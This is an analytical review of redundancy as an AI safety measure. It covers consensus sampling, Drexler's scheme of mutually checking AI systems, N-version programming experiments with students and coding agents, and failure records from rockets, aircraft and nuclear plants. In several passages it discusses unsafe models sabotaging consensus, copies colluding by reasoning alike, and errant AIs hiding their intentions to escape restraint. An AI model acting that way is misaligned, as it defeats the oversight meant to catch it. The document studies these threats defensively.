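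The second experiment used Janus-Pro-7B, an open model that generates images. For each of 30 prompts, such as "a lighthouse during a storm", an unsafe source hid a made-up card number in its pictures. Consensus sampling never returned a picture with a hidden number. It abstained on 37 per cent of prompts with one round, 10 per cent with three and none with four. The paper reasonably describes the experiment as a sanity check. With only 30 prompts, the results are statistically compatible with an unsafe rate of up to 12 per cent. More importantly, both safe sources were the same model, so their overlap was complete. Consensus sampling would abstain much more often with two independently trained models.

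### A variant that always answers

*Towards Provably Secure Generative AI* (2025) proposes a version that never abstains, called reliable consensus sampling. It begins in the same way but keeps a record of the outputs it rejects. After *R* rejections, it takes the few that came closest to acceptance. For each of these, it adds up the *k* − *s* highest probabilities that the models give it, and it returns the output with the largest total. According to the paper, this last step guards against unsafe models, which can sabotage the original algorithm by giving very low probabilities to good answers.

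The change weakens the guarantee because it adds a second term to the limit on the risk. This term is the chance of *R* rejections in a row multiplied by the chance that the fallback answer is harmful. The paper treats it as negligible because it shrinks as *R* grows, but it shrinks very slowly when there is little overlap. If each round has a 2 per cent chance of success, all ten rounds end in rejection 82 per cent of the time.

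The fallback also reverses the original's principle, because it relies on the models that rate an output highest. In the example with A, B and X, a one-round version returns whatever it draws, so X comes out 27 per cent of the time, the same as with no safeguard. With three rounds, the original abstains in 9 per cent of cases, and the variant returns X in more than half of those.

The paper reports that 77 per cent of the variant's responses came from safe models, against 13 per cent for the original, but this measure counts every abstention as a failure. The same data also show how often an unsafe model supplied the answer.

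| Simulated situation | Original abstains | Original answers from an unsafe model | Variant answers from an unsafe model |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fewer than half the models unsafe | 72% | 8% | 17% |
| About half unsafe | 73% | 12% | 19% |
| Unsafe models collude | 83% | 16% | 32% |

In all three situations the variant passed on answers from unsafe models more often, and in two of them about twice as often. That added risk may be acceptable for a chatbot that has to say something, but it seems unwise for an agent that can stop and ask a person. The figures are weak evidence about real attacks, because the experimenters built the safe models' probabilities from the outputs of small Qwen models and simulated the unsafe models by distorting those probabilities. They also recorded only which model an answer came from, not whether it was harmful.

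### Trustworthy systems from untrusted parts

Consensus sampling needs some of its models to be safe. Eric Drexler thinks people can manage without trusting any single model, an argument he made in a long report for Oxford University's Future of Humanity Institute and restated in 2025 in *AI Safety Without Trusting AI*. In his scheme, an organisation of AI systems with separate roles handles large tasks. Some systems compete to propose plans and criticise one another's proposals. People choose a plan, with advice from systems that compete to find problems in it. Specialised agents carry it out in small steps, while other systems monitor the work and report to people. Trustworthiness is then a property of the arrangement, as it is in a company whose auditors check the accountants' work independently.

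The usual objection is that the systems would collude. One critic imagined 20 entities much smarter than people, all of which would do better by cooperating than by exposing one another. The critic thought it was hubris to expect them to betray each other because a human had arranged the incentives that way. Copies of one model are a particular worry because they may coordinate without communicating, by reasoning alike.

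Drexler replies that collusion depends on conditions that the builder controls. It is easiest among a few similar systems that talk freely and deal with each other repeatedly, especially if it can succeed even when one of them defects. It is hard when many systems have different training, opposed goals, limited channels of communication and little knowledge of each other's situation, and any one of them can expose the rest. He adds that builders have other reasons to choose most of the conditions that make collusion hard, since varied proposers and critics also give better answers. He suggests denying copies a shared clock, which makes it harder for them to act simultaneously, and rerunning them from saved states to see what they would do in altered circumstances. He accepts that for some purposes a builder has to count several copies as one source of information.

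The two sides are partly answering different questions. Drexler wants to refute the claim that advanced systems will inevitably collude, so he needs only one arrangement in which they would not, and he is right that an example of a bad arrangement does not refute him. But the owner of a particular system needs to know whether that system resists collusion, and Drexler offers a list of favourable conditions without a theorem or a test. Some of these conditions are hard to meet at present, because language models learn from much the same text and a builder who wants many different members has only a few model families to choose from. Drexler's case is also strongest for systems that answer single questions with no memory of earlier ones. The members of an agent that works through 1,000 steps, leaving files and notes as it goes, have many more chances to coordinate.

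A blog post called *“Redundant” AI alignment* models a related case, in which many separate AIs try to restrain any one of them that goes out of control. Each AI has a randomly drawn level of capability and some probability of going out of control. If the others cannot combine their efforts, an AI that goes out of control escapes whenever it is the most capable. The risk of catastrophe is then the probability that the most capable AI goes out of control, and adding more AIs does not reduce it.

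Adding AIs increases the risk if more capable ones are more likely to go out of control. Suppose one AI in ten is exceptionally capable and has a 5 per cent chance of going out of control, while the rest have a 1 per cent chance. A single AI then has a 1.4 per cent risk. A group of ten probably includes an exceptional one, which raises the risk to 3.6 per cent. This is another form of Christiano's worry about unequal abilities.

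If the AIs can pool their capabilities perfectly, the result usually reverses, and the risk tends towards zero as the group grows. The post models the cases between these extremes by varying how much capability is lost in collaboration. At the middle setting, 100 equally capable AIs working together are only as strong as ten would be with perfect teamwork. The post also considers cases where escape is easier than capture, as it might be if an errant AI can hide its intentions until the right moment.

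The author then ran simulations with guessed values, including an average 5 per cent chance that any one AI goes out of control. In 95 per cent of the simulated scenarios where the AIs differed only moderately in capability, the risk was below 15 per cent with ten AIs and below 1 per cent with 200. After a long period of compounding improvements, the gaps in capability were much wider, and risks above 10 per cent remained quite likely even with 200 AIs. The author concluded that redundancy would probably help while superhuman AI is new but might lose its value quickly afterwards. These numbers depend mostly on the guesses, and the model assumes that AIs that go out of control never help each other, although Drexler's critics expect them to.

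## Experiments with independently written programs

Researchers have tested whether separately made parts fail independently, most thoroughly with ordinary computer programs. In N-version programming, an idea from 1978, several teams write the same program from one specification without consulting one another. The programs, called versions, run on the same inputs, and the system uses the answer that most of them give. Supporters hoped that separate teams would make different mistakes.

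Some advocates of this approach argued that each version could be less reliable than a single program would have to be, because the vote would make up the difference. They also argued that developers could test the versions by comparing them with each other, without working out the right answers. One suggestion was that hobbyists could supply the programs by mail order. All of this depended on the versions failing independently.

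### Twenty-seven programs and a million tests

*An Experimental Evaluation of the Assumption of Independence in Multi-Version Programming* (Knight and Leveson, 1986) reports an experiment that tested whether independently written programs fail independently. Nine students at the University of Virginia and 18 at the University of California, Irvine, each wrote a Pascal program for a simple anti-missile system. The program reads up to 100 points from a radar, checks 15 conditions, most of them geometric, and decides whether to launch an interceptor. The students were told not to discuss the work with each other. Each program then had to pass its own set of 200 random tests, because a common set would have removed the same faults from all of them.

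The researchers next ran all 27 programs on the same million random inputs and compared the results with those of a reference program, which had already been through several million tests. A program failed a test if any of its 241 results, most of them intermediate steps, differed from the reference. Even by this strict standard, six programs never failed, and the worst succeeded on 99 per cent of inputs. Knight and Leveson estimated that a million such inputs, each representing an unusual radar event, would correspond to about 20 years of use.

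To test for independence, Knight and Leveson used each program's failure rate to calculate how often two or more programs would fail on the same input if their failures were independent. They did not print the expected number, but Shape of Code's *Reliability via N-version programming?* (2026) calculates it as 127. The actual number was 1,255, and on two inputs eight programs failed at once. The gap was 100 standard deviations, and 2.33 would have been enough to reject independence with 99 per cent confidence.

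About half of the 45 faults turned up in two or more programs. Four programmers compared the cosines of two angles instead of the angles themselves. The two comparisons agree in exact arithmetic, but rounding could make them differ in borderline cases. At least two other programmers checked whether three points lay on a straight line by testing whether the angle between them was zero, and forgot that it could also be 180 degrees. Programs with the same mistake did not always fail on the same inputs. The cosine mistake caused between 71 and 206 failures in each program that contained it, but made more than one program fail on the same input only eight times. The straight-line mistake caused 231 failures in one program and 37 in another, and the first program failed every time the second did.

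Differences between the programmers did little to prevent common faults. In a preliminary analysis, every common fault appeared in programs from both universities. The programmer with the most experience with such systems, who had worked at NASA's Jet Propulsion Laboratory, made several of the same mistakes as the others.

Some later papers misdescribe this experiment. Ron and colleagues, who repeated it in 2026, write that 24 of the programs failed at least once, but the original table shows 21. They also give the original threshold as 2.576 instead of 2.33. Neither error affects the conclusion, because the result of 100 is far above both thresholds. *A Systematic Methodology for Evaluating Failure Independence in LLM-Generated Code* (Nogueira, Pattabiraman and colleagues, 2026) makes a more important error by attributing the joint failures partly to ambiguous specifications. Knight and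 Leveson considered and rejected that explanation. They had rewritten the specification after an earlier experiment exposed its ambiguities, and they believed none of the common faults came from it. They blamed gaps in the programmers' understanding of geometry and computer arithmetic, which a clearer specification would not have filled.

### The case for voting anyway

Knight and Leveson advised against relying on N-version programming where lives were at stake until there was more evidence. They did not say that it never works. In *A Reply to the Criticisms of the Knight & Leveson Experiment*, they wrote that they had tested only one hypothesis, that failures are statistically independent.

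Their published counts can also be used to calculate how well majority voting would have worked. The average program failed on 702 inputs in a million. A majority vote, averaged over every possible group of three programs, would have failed on about 37. If the programs had failed independently, the vote would have failed on about one. Correlated failures therefore removed most of the theoretical benefit, but voting would still have reduced failures 19-fold.

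Hatton (1997), in *Are N average software versions better than 1 good version?*, reanalysed the same data and took this more hopeful view. The version printed in *IEEE Software*, *N-version Design vs. One Good Version*, concludes that diverse programs running in parallel are significantly better than the best single program that current methods can produce, especially where failure is expensive. Hatton thought that a project with a fixed budget would do better with three ordinary programs than with one very good one.

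Littlewood, Popov and Strigini (2000), in *N-version design Versus one Good Version*, agreed that diverse programs are more reliable on average, but objected that Hatton's comparison depends on an assumption about the size of the gain from voting that may be wrong. *N-Version Programming... For the nth Time* (2009), a blog post, accepts that the extra versions bring some improvement, but argues that the same money usually buys more reliability when spent on one program or on other kinds of protection.

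AI has made it very cheap to write another version of a small program. It has also made it possible to repeat the original experiment with AI writing the programs.

### Programs written by coding agents

Ron and colleagues gave the original specification to AI coding agents. They combined 23 models with three programming languages (Pascal, Python and Rust) and had each of the 69 configurations write one program. The models ran in five coding tools: Cursor, Claude Code, OpenAI Codex, Gemini and OpenCode. Twelve configurations produced no usable program, five programs crashed and four gave a wrong answer on the 200 entry tests. Ron and colleagues then tested the other 48 programs on a million random inputs.

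The agents wrote more reliable programs than the students, at least on this task. Of the agents' 48 programs, 27 (56 per cent) never failed, compared with 22 per cent of the students' programs. But two or more of the agents' programs failed on the same input for 429 inputs, when 115 would be expected if the programs failed independently.

The most common mistake was computing the wrong circle. Two of the conditions depend on whether three radar points fit inside a circle of a given radius. A correct program finds the smallest circle that encloses the points, but many of the agents' programs computed the circumcircle, which passes through all three. The two circles are the same if the points form a triangle with no angle above 90 degrees, but the circumcircle of a long, flat triangle can be far larger. For example, a circle of radius 5 encloses the points (0, 0), (10, 0) and (5, 1), but their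 circumcircle has a radius of 13. A program with this mistake would wrongly report that these points do not fit in a circle of radius 6.

Ron and colleagues trace most of the errors to weaknesses in the specification. That explanation is doubtful for the circle mistake, because the specified test is whether a circle can contain the points, with no mention of a circle that passes through them. The mistake looks more like the gaps in knowledge of geometry that Knight and Leveson described.

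The same mistake appeared across programming languages and coding tools, which had been varied to produce diversity. In 81 of the 146 pairs of programs in different languages where both programs failed at least once, the two failed on exactly the same inputs. The same was true of 87 of the 158 such pairs written with different coding tools. The one exception was Codex, whose 11 accepted programs never failed.

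Ron and colleagues then calculated how often a majority vote would have failed in each of the 17,296 possible groups of three programs. The average number of failures fell from 387 for a single program to 131 for a group. The worst single program failed 10,469 times, and the worst groups 419 times.

The 419 failures are the ones voting could not remove. The published totals match exactly if 18 of the 48 programs share the circle mistake and fail on the same 419 inputs. Any group of three with at least two of those programs will get all 419 wrong, because the two outvote a correct third program. There are 5,406 such groups, almost a third of the total. Voting does remove the other failures of the programs in these groups, so none of the groups fails more than 419 times.

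This also explains why the share of flawless results rises so little, from 56 per cent of single programs to 68 per cent of groups. A randomly chosen program has a 37.5 per cent chance of containing the circle mistake, and a randomly chosen group of three has a 31 per cent chance of including at least two programs that contain it. When more than a third of the programs share a mistake, a majority vote among three barely reduces the chance that it produces a wrong result.

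The fall in the average looks more impressive because one program, the one with 10,469 failures, accounted for over half of all failures, and two other programs can easily outvote its rare mistakes. Without that program, voting would lower the average only from 173 to about 123. The students' results had a similar outlier, so their 19-fold improvement probably overstates the benefit of voting too. Still, the difference between the students' 19-fold gain and the agents' threefold gain supports Littlewood and colleagues' objection to Hatton. The gain from voting varies from one set of programs to another, and here it was smaller for the programs that were better individually.

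Stopping the system whenever the three programs disagree would make better use of them than majority voting. Railway signals in Gothenburg followed a similar rule, turning red when their two programs differed. The circle mistake would then go unnoticed only if all three programs contained it, which is true of 816 groups, or less than 5 per cent of all groups. In the other 4,590 groups that fail on the 419 inputs, one program has the right answer but is outvoted, so the new rule would stop the system. Like any rule that requires agreement, this one suits only jobs that can wait, such as the database job.

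### Better than average, worse than the best

Nogueira and colleagues tested a much wider range of tasks. They selected 224 problems from programming contests, leaving out those that nearly every model solved or nearly every model failed. Twelve models wrote programs in five languages, with three styles of prompt and five attempts at each combination, producing 900 programs per problem. The researchers discarded the programs that failed three basic tests, about 41 per cent. They ran the rest on about 30 further tests per problem, two-thirds of them edge cases such as the largest permitted input.

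Among programs that failed at least one test, about two-thirds of pairs failed together significantly more often than chance would explain. On the edge cases the figure was 72 per cent. Voting raised the average share of problems solved from 88 per cent for single programs to 90 per cent for groups of three and 91 per cent for groups of five. These success rates deserve some caution, because only about 68 per cent of the programs that survived the first screening passed every test. The comparisons between groups are probably more reliable.

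To compare groups of different quality, Nogueira and colleagues divided the improvement from voting by the improvement it would have brought if failures were independent. For example, if voting raises success from 88 to 91 per cent but would have raised it to 95 with independent failures, the ratio is three-sevenths, or 0.43. The measured ratio was 0.43 for groups of three and 0.44 for groups of five, so in both cases voting delivered less than half of the gain possible with independent failures.

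The choice of models mattered most. Groups of three programs from a single model achieved 0.27 of the possible gain, compared with 0.44 for groups from mixed models. Mixing languages raised the figure from 0.37 to 0.44, and mixing prompts raised it from 0.41 to 0.44. For all 12 models, adding programs from a different model helped more than adding programs from the same one. The best pairing, GPT-OSS with Gemini 2.0 Flash, reached 0.59 with three programs and 0.69 with five. Voting with five programs from two weak models, Ministral 3 and a small Qwen coding model, gave worse results than their average program.

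No combination beat the best single model, GPT-OSS, which solved 98 per cent of the problems alone. The most reliable pair, GPT-OSS with GPT-4.1-mini, solved 97 per cent. Nogueira and colleagues advise developers to test the strongest model on its own before paying for a combination.

They also read about 650 faulty programs and found that different failures often had the same cause. One problem required programs to work out how values on a grid were connected. The 34 faulty programs failed in 16 patterns, but most had relied on overall quantities, such as the size of the grid, instead of its layout. Measuring diversity by which tests each program failed would therefore have overestimated it. On another problem, 254 programs used a method that was too slow for large inputs, and 209 of them came from four models. The strongest models did not make that mistake.

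In 2026 studies, Ron and colleagues call N-version programming with agents useful, while Nogueira and colleagues doubt that it is worth the resources it uses. Most of this apparent disagreement disappears when the vote in each experiment is compared with both the average member of the ensemble and the best one.

| | Students, 1986 | Coding agents, 2026 | Twelve models, 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Average single program | 702 failures per million | 387 failures per million | 88% of problems solved |
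| Average vote of three | 37 failures per million | 131 failures per million | 90% of problems solved |
| Best single program or model | No failures | No failures | 98% of problems solved |

Voting did better than the average program in all three experiments, but never better than the best one. In the first two, it could not have beaten the best program because some programs had no failures.

On these results, an owner should run the best program alone, but identifying it is hard. A program with the circle mistake has a 92 per cent chance of passing 200 random tests, so the entry tests could not reliably distinguish it from a flawless one. About 7,000 tests would expose the mistake 95 per cent of the time, but someone has to know the right answers. An owner without those answers can still run several versions on the same inputs and investigate every disagreement, which may be a better use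 of the extra versions than letting them vote.

Both studies are limited in scope. Ron and colleagues used one small task and took only one program from each configuration, so a second attempt by the same agents might give different counts. Nogueira and colleagues tested mostly small or older models and left out the largest ones, partly because of cost. They found that stronger models failed in more distinctive ways, which gives some hope for combining today's leading models. However, contest problems are short and precisely worded, and the researchers expect programs for messier real-world tasks to share at least as many mistakes.

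### Wrong instructions and long jobs

All of these experiments count a program as right if it agrees with a reference built from the same specification, so they cannot detect errors in the specification itself. Ghanem (2026), in *Builder, Defender, Breaker*, notes that such errors pass every check that compares a program with the specification, and he makes people responsible for deciding what it should require. If a company's specification requires discarding closed accounts that the law requires the company to keep, three programs that implement it correctly will all discard those accounts, and neither a vote nor a rule requiring agreement will detect the error.

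When a specification is ambiguous, the reference program can also determine which answers count as correct. Some programs written by Gemini 3.1 Pro measured an angle from the opposite side to the one the reference program used, which the specification arguably allows. Because of rounding, the two methods gave different results in borderline cases, and Ron and colleagues counted these differences as failures. The same programs could have been counted as correct against a different reference program.

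Some versions are deliberately written to behave the same way as a reference program. *Galápagos* (Ron, Gaspar and colleagues, 2024) used a language model to rewrite 30 existing functions from cryptography and multimedia software, and a formal checker to prove that the rewritten functions did the same thing as the originals. The rewrites were meant to guard against bugs in compilers, the programs that translate code into machine instructions, since a compiler that mistranslates one version may translate another correctly. The method works well for this purpose, but any mistake in the original function remains in every proven copy.

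The number of tests also limits what these experiments can show. A program that passes a million random tests could still fail about three times in a million, and showing that it fails less than once in a billion would take billions of tests. Butler and Finelli argue in *The Infeasibility of Experimental Quantification of Life-Critical Software Reliability* that experiments therefore cannot justify the assumption of independence at the reliability levels that life-critical systems need. Tests on random inputs are also weak evidence of how well a program would withstand an attacker.

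These results are hardest to extend to agents that work for hours. Under the original specification, earlier calls to the program have no effect on later ones, so every test starts afresh. But if an agent misreads an account at step 10 and writes the mistake in its notes, both it and a second agent that reads those notes may repeat the mistake at later steps, such as step 500. Ron and colleagues acknowledge that their results may not carry over to long-running services that keep information from one request to the next, and they did not test failures of networks or outside tools.

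For the database job, an owner could avoid part of this problem by having three agents each write a migration script instead of moving the accounts directly. The owner could run the scripts on a copy of the data and use an ordinary program to compare their output row by row. This setup would be much closer to the conditions of these experiments. If one script mishandled customers with two surnames and the other two did not, the comparison would find every such account before anyone changed the real database.

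## The operating record of redundant machines

Engineers have built redundancy into rockets, spacecraft, airliners and nuclear plants for decades. These machines operate in conditions that no experimenter chose, and when one fails, investigators often publish the causes in detail. The records show how often machines failed and why. Unlike the experiments with separately written programs, they don't show what would have happened without redundancy, because nobody repeats a flight with the spare computers removed.

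### A backup with the same software

The European rocket Ariane 5 exploded about 40 seconds into its first flight, on 4 June 1996. It carried two inertial reference units with identical hardware and software, which measured its movements and the direction it was pointing. One unit was active, and the other ran alongside it, ready to take over at once. The official inquiry traced the explosion to a number that was too large for the space the software had for it (Lions, 1996, *Ariane 5 Flight 501 Failure*).

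The software came almost unchanged from Ariane 4. One part aligned the unit before launch and had no use after lift-off, but an old Ariane 4 requirement kept it running for about 40 seconds of flight. This part converted a value related to horizontal velocity into a 16-bit integer, which cannot exceed 32,767. Ariane 5 gained horizontal speed much faster than Ariane 4, so the value was too large and the conversion failed. The specification required a unit to shut down its processor after any such error. The backup unit shut down first, and the active unit followed in the next 72-millisecond data cycle. The active unit then sent out diagnostic data, which the main computer treated as flight data. The computer swung the engine nozzles to their limit, and the rocket veered off course and broke up.

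This redundancy would have handled a broken gyroscope in one unit, the kind of failure the designers had in mind. Lions blames a culture of "only addressing random hardware failures". Shutting down a unit and using the other one makes sense when hardware breaks, but if the fault is in shared software, the same rule shuts down two units whose hardware still works.

A separately programmed backup might have saved the Ariane 5 rocket. Engineers had found seven variables that could cause this kind of error but protected only four, partly to limit the processor's workload. They thought the other three were physically limited or had a large safety margin. A second team might have protected all seven, but it would have had to follow the same shutdown rule. It also would not have known what speeds to expect, because the project partners had agreed to leave the rocket's trajectory out of the unit's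 specification.

Better tests would have been a surer remedy. According to Lions, feeding simulated Ariane 5 flight data to a real unit would have exposed the fault, but the full-flight simulations simulated the units in software. ESA's *Ariane 501* (1996) reports that after the inquiry, the programme planned to use real equipment in such tests wherever possible and to stop units from shutting down when they detected a fault.

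The accident is also a clear case of the distribution shift Byrnes describes. The software had been reliable on Ariane 4, but that record was poor evidence of how it would behave on a different trajectory, and running a second copy added no protection.

### A backup written by another company

Pilots could not fly the Space Shuttle without its computers. During ascent and re-entry, four identical computers ran the same software and compared their outputs. United Space Alliance (2007), the company that operated the Shuttle for NASA, explains that with four computers, one could fail and two of the remaining three could still outvote a second faulty one. In December 1983, two of the computers crashed within minutes of each other before re-entry. The crew restarted one and landed safely.

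All four computers ran the same software, so the vote could not protect against a mistake in it. NASA's *Space Shuttle Avionics System* gives this as one reason for adding a backup, which the original design lacked. The other reason was the complexity of keeping four computers tightly synchronised. NASA therefore loaded a fifth computer with separately written software, and the crew could switch to it by hand.

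Jenkins's *Advanced Vehicle Automation and Computers Aboard the Shuttle* describes how NASA kept the Shuttle's primary and backup software apart. IBM wrote the primary software. Rockwell wrote the backup with its own requirements and development tools and none of IBM's code, though both companies used the same programming language. NASA estimated that testing every path through the primary software's 500,000 words of code would take 10,000 years. The backup was much simpler, with about 12,000 words of instructions, roughly half of them for flight control, so Rockwell could test it far more thoroughly.

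NASA also spent heavily on the primary software, paying about $1,000 per line when the government's average was about $50. An analysis after the Challenger accident found 0.11 remaining errors per 1,000 lines, compared with 10 to 12 in typical critical software. Hatton and his critics argued over whether to buy one very good program or several ordinary ones, while NASA bought one very good program and a small, different one.

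About 20 minutes before the Shuttle's planned first launch in 1981, the backup computer could not synchronise with the other four, which had started processing 40 milliseconds too early, and NASA called off the attempt. The programming error had survived thousands of hours of testing, and engineers later estimated that it would have appeared in only one launch in 67. Jenkins traces the problem to a difference between the two programs. IBM's software ran tasks in order of priority, while Rockwell's ran them in fixed time slots. Using two different programs protected against shared mistakes, but it also created a new way to fail where the programs had to work together. NASA's *Computers in Spaceflight* concludes that managing the Shuttle's redundancy "became a large problem in itself".

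NASA had intended to remove the backup after the test flights but kept it because engineers went on changing the primary software, and any change could introduce an error. No flight had needed the backup when Jenkins wrote his account, so its flight record cannot show whether it would have worked. NASA cancelled a planned trial in orbit in 1982, although a research aircraft had used the backup software in practice landings. The flight record is also weak evidence that the backup was unnecessary. Even if none of the Shuttle's 135 flights needed it, the true rate of need could have been as high as one flight in 45.

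### Airliners with different kinds of computer

In a fly-by-wire airliner, the pilot's controls send signals to computers, which move the control surfaces. The Airbus A330 has three primary flight computers and two secondary ones. Airbus gave the two kinds different processors and software, so that a design fault in one kind would be less likely to disable the other. Each primary computer also has one channel that calculates a command and a second that monitors it, and the computer shuts down if the two differ by too much.

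On 14 June 2020, an A330 lost all three primary computers almost simultaneously as it touched down in Taipei. According to the Taiwanese investigators' findings, reproduced in the online accident database ASN, the two channels in each computer had drifted out of step. At touchdown the computers switched to a different set of steering rules while the pilot was pressing the rudder pedals. The first computer's two channels therefore calculated rudder commands that differed by more than the permitted amount, and the computer shut down. Control passed to the second computer and then to the third, which both shut down for the same reason.

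The aircraft lost its ground spoilers, thrust reversers and automatic brakes. The pilots braked manually and stopped about 30 feet before the end of the runway, and nobody was hurt. In *A real-world Byzantine failure*, the safety engineer Daniels (2021) classed the event as a Byzantine failure, a fault in which different parts of a system receive conflicting information about the same thing.

As on Ariane 5, a protective check had switched off working computers. Passing control to an identical computer did not help, because it faced the same conditions a moment later. An agent that retries a failed step with a fresh copy of the same model may fail for the same reason. The secondary computers were different, but they could not perform the three functions that depended on the primaries. Manual braking still worked without the primary computers and was just enough to stop the aircraft on the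 runway.

In October 2025, a JetBlue A320 pitched down without a command from its pilots. The event involved a weakness shared across a whole fleet. AVweb's *EASA Issues Emergency Directive On A320 Aircraft* quotes the European regulator EASA as saying that the autopilot stayed engaged and the plane lost altitude only briefly. Airbus suspected a malfunction in one of the computers that control the elevators and ailerons, and found that intense solar radiation could corrupt its data.

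According to EASA (2026), a software update made the A320's computer susceptible to radiation. ch-aviation's *Airbus recalls around 6,000 A320s* (2025) reports that about 6,000 aircraft needed new software or hardware. Redundancy should handle radiation well, because it strikes computers at random and would not have hit all those aircraft at the same moment, but the update had given them all the same weakness. A developer who updates a popular AI model can likewise change thousands of agents at once, including every member of an ensemble of copies of that model.

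### Nuclear plants and a nuclear bomb

Nuclear regulators keep separate records of common-cause failures, in which several pieces of equipment fail for the same reason, such as the same maintenance mistake. In the United States, analysts look for these in plants' reports of equipment failures and use the counts to estimate how often units of each type fail together. The owners of AI agents have no comparable records, so they usually have to guess β, the share of failures that affect all members of an ensemble at once. Even in the nuclear industry, the estimates rely on judgement, because an analyst has to decide whether two failures had the same cause.

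Spare generators protect a plant well if one of them fails to start. They gave Fukushima Daiichi much less protection in March 2011, when a tsunami larger than the plant's designers had allowed for flooded the generators or the electrical equipment they needed. One emergency generator, at reactor 6, kept working. It was air-cooled, while most of the others needed sea water, and it stood in a separate building. In *Where AI Assurance Might Go Wrong*, Bloomfield and Rushby (2024) make the general point that engineers can often use redundancy to cope with the events they designed for, but that events beyond these are much harder to withstand.

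*Adapting cybersecurity frameworks to manage frontier AI risks* (Ee, O'Brien and colleagues, 2023) describes how an American B-52 bomber broke up over Goldsboro, North Carolina, in January 1961 and released two nuclear bombs. One of them began its detonation sequence. The fall disengaged one of its four safety mechanisms, and the break-up of the aircraft defeated two more. The last mechanism, a simple low-voltage switch, prevented the detonation.

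Redundancy prevented a nuclear explosion at Goldsboro, but it provided much less protection than the number of mechanisms suggests. If each of the four mechanisms had a 1 per cent chance of failing, and the failures were independent, all four would fail once in 100 million times. Once a crash has disabled three of them, the chance that the fourth also fails is 1 per cent. The US nuclear regulator's definition of defence in depth, which Ee and colleagues quote, requires the layers to be independent as well as redundant.

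### Objections to redundancy

The political scientist Scott Sagan, who studied accidents and near-accidents with American nuclear weapons, argued that redundancy can make a system less safe. Extra parts add complexity and can interact in unforeseen ways, as the Shuttle's computers did before the first launch. People may also take less care when they expect someone else to catch a mistake, or use the extra safety as a reason to take bigger risks. One of his examples was security at nuclear sites, where each additional guard is another person who might help a thief. Christiano's three-agent design has a similar problem, since drawing more agents raises the chance of including a hostile one.

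Neglect is especially likely when a failure has no visible effect. MIRI's *A Reliability Engineer Reviews Frontier AI Research*, an essay by a former ExxonMobil engineer, calls this a hidden failure and gives the example of a flat spare tyre, which a driver may not notice until they need the spare. Regular inspection is the usual remedy. If a spare part breaks on average once in ten years and someone checks it every year, it will be broken about 5 per cent of the time. With monthly checks, the figure is about 0.4 per cent.

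A vote can hide failures in the same way. In the database job, three members that each err independently on one step in 1,000 have a 99.7 per cent chance of finishing correctly. If an update breaks one member so that it is always wrong, the vote still gives the right answer whenever the other two are right, so most steps look normal. But the chance of finishing the whole job correctly falls to about 14 per cent, below the 37 per cent chance of a single working agent. An owner who looks only at the result of each vote may not notice the fault until the job has gone wrong, but can detect it almost immediately by recording how often each member disagrees with the others.

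John Downer, a sociologist of technology, objects to how regulators and manufacturers use redundancy in calculations. Aircraft safety rules require that some failures happen less than once in a billion hours of flight. Nobody can test a computer for a billion hours, which is more than 100,000 years. But a manufacturer might show that each of two computers fails at most once in 32,000 hours, and multiply the two probabilities to get about one in a billion. The multiplication is valid only if the failures are independent, and, as Butler and Finelli argued, experiments cannot establish independence at such low failure rates. If just 1 per cent of failures affect both computers, they fail together about once in 3 million hours, roughly 300 times the permitted rate.

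Engineers can accept much of this criticism without giving up redundancy. Bloomfield and Rushby, who have worked on safety-critical software for decades, have little doubt that separately developed components make systems more reliable overall. They agree that the benefit is very hard to measure and that nobody can assume the components fail independently. They think diversity probably makes a system significantly safer but adds much less to justified confidence that it is safe. This answers Sagan better than Downer, because a regulator has to decide whether to approve a particular aircraft, and an unmeasured benefit does not support a failure figure of one in a billion.

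They also advise engineers to use safety mechanisms that keep problems from spreading, rather than ones that tie a system's parts more closely together. The Shuttle's backup followed this advice only in part. It was small and its code was separate, but it had to synchronise with the primary computers.

### From machines to AI agents

Joshua Achiam, then OpenAI's head of mission alignment, claimed that ordinary engineering practice could make advanced AI safe, starting from a specification, perhaps 300 pages long, of what the system should do. He thought that people worried about catastrophic risks from AI were making a serious mistake by neglecting this work. Byrnes replied that such practice depends on knowing exactly what the system is supposed to do in every situation that matters. Byrnes's former colleagues could meet this condition when they built a sensor, which had to report a certain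 quantity at fixed intervals, with errors below a stated limit, as long as conditions stayed within a stated range.

Nobody could write such a specification for an AI that founds and runs a company. Byrnes pointed out that Jeff Bezos could not have followed a plan for a cloud-computing business when he started Amazon in 1994, because the modern cloud-computing business did not exist yet. An AI that could build a company as Bezos did would be valuable because it could work out what to do when nobody can specify it in advance.

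One reader of Byrnes's post explained why Achiam's view appeals to people who work on current systems. AI companies already write long specifications of how their models should respond to medical questions or requests for help with weapons, and these documents grow as the models become more capable. But they are much less exact than a sensor's specification. They describe good behaviour in words the model has to interpret, so a developer can follow normal engineering procedures and still not know whether an unusual response meets the specification.

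Byrnes also considered a specification that lists only what the AI must not do, such as breaking the law. He thought this would be just as difficult, since nobody knows how to build an AI that reliably obeys such a rule in new situations. His objection is convincing for a rule that broad, but some prohibitions are much easier to enforce. A short program can block every command that would delete a customer's account, regardless of how the agent chose the command.

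The aircraft record supports Byrnes's emphasis on specifications, but it also shows that an exact specification can be wrong. According to Bloomfield and Rushby, no accident involving a modern aircraft has resulted from a failure to check that the system met its safety requirements. They attribute the accidents to flaws in the requirements or in the hazard analysis behind them. Their main example is the two fatal crashes of the Boeing 737 MAX, whose automatic control system could push the nose down because of a fault in a single sensor. The aircraft had two such sensors, but the system used only one at a time, and Boeing had not recognised that this function needed both.

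Separately written programs protect mainly against mistakes in implementing a specification, and on this account those mistakes have not caused the accidents. The programs may still be useful, but aircraft software also goes through slow and expensive checks, so we cannot tell from the record how much of its success came from the checks and how much from the redundancy.

Bloomfield and Rushby are less confident about AI because people do not understand in detail how a trained model works. Engineers cannot check its design as they would an autopilot's, and random tests and deliberate attacks on the model provide very little confidence by the standards of critical systems. Bloomfield and Rushby therefore recommend surrounding the AI with other components, including diverse replicas and simpler programs, called guards, that check its behaviour while it runs. A nuclear reactor's protection system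 similarly monitors a few quantities, such as temperature and pressure, without modelling everything inside the core.

Guards need realistic tests too. Bloomfield and colleagues tested a self-driving golf cart with a laser sensor that was supposed to detect obstacles in the camera's blind spot and stop the cart. In laboratory tests with the real cart, the sensor missed some of these obstacles or misjudged their distance. The problem had not appeared in full simulation, just as Ariane 5's simulations had not revealed the fault in its inertial units.

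A guard is most useful when checking a result is much easier than producing it. The database job partly meets this condition, because a short program can check that every customer in the old database appears exactly once in the new one and that the account balances match. The program would catch a missing account even if every member of an ensemble had omitted it. It is much harder to check whether a company's new business plan is good, and a guard for that might need nearly as much judgement as the agent it supervises.

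## Experiments on redundancy within one model

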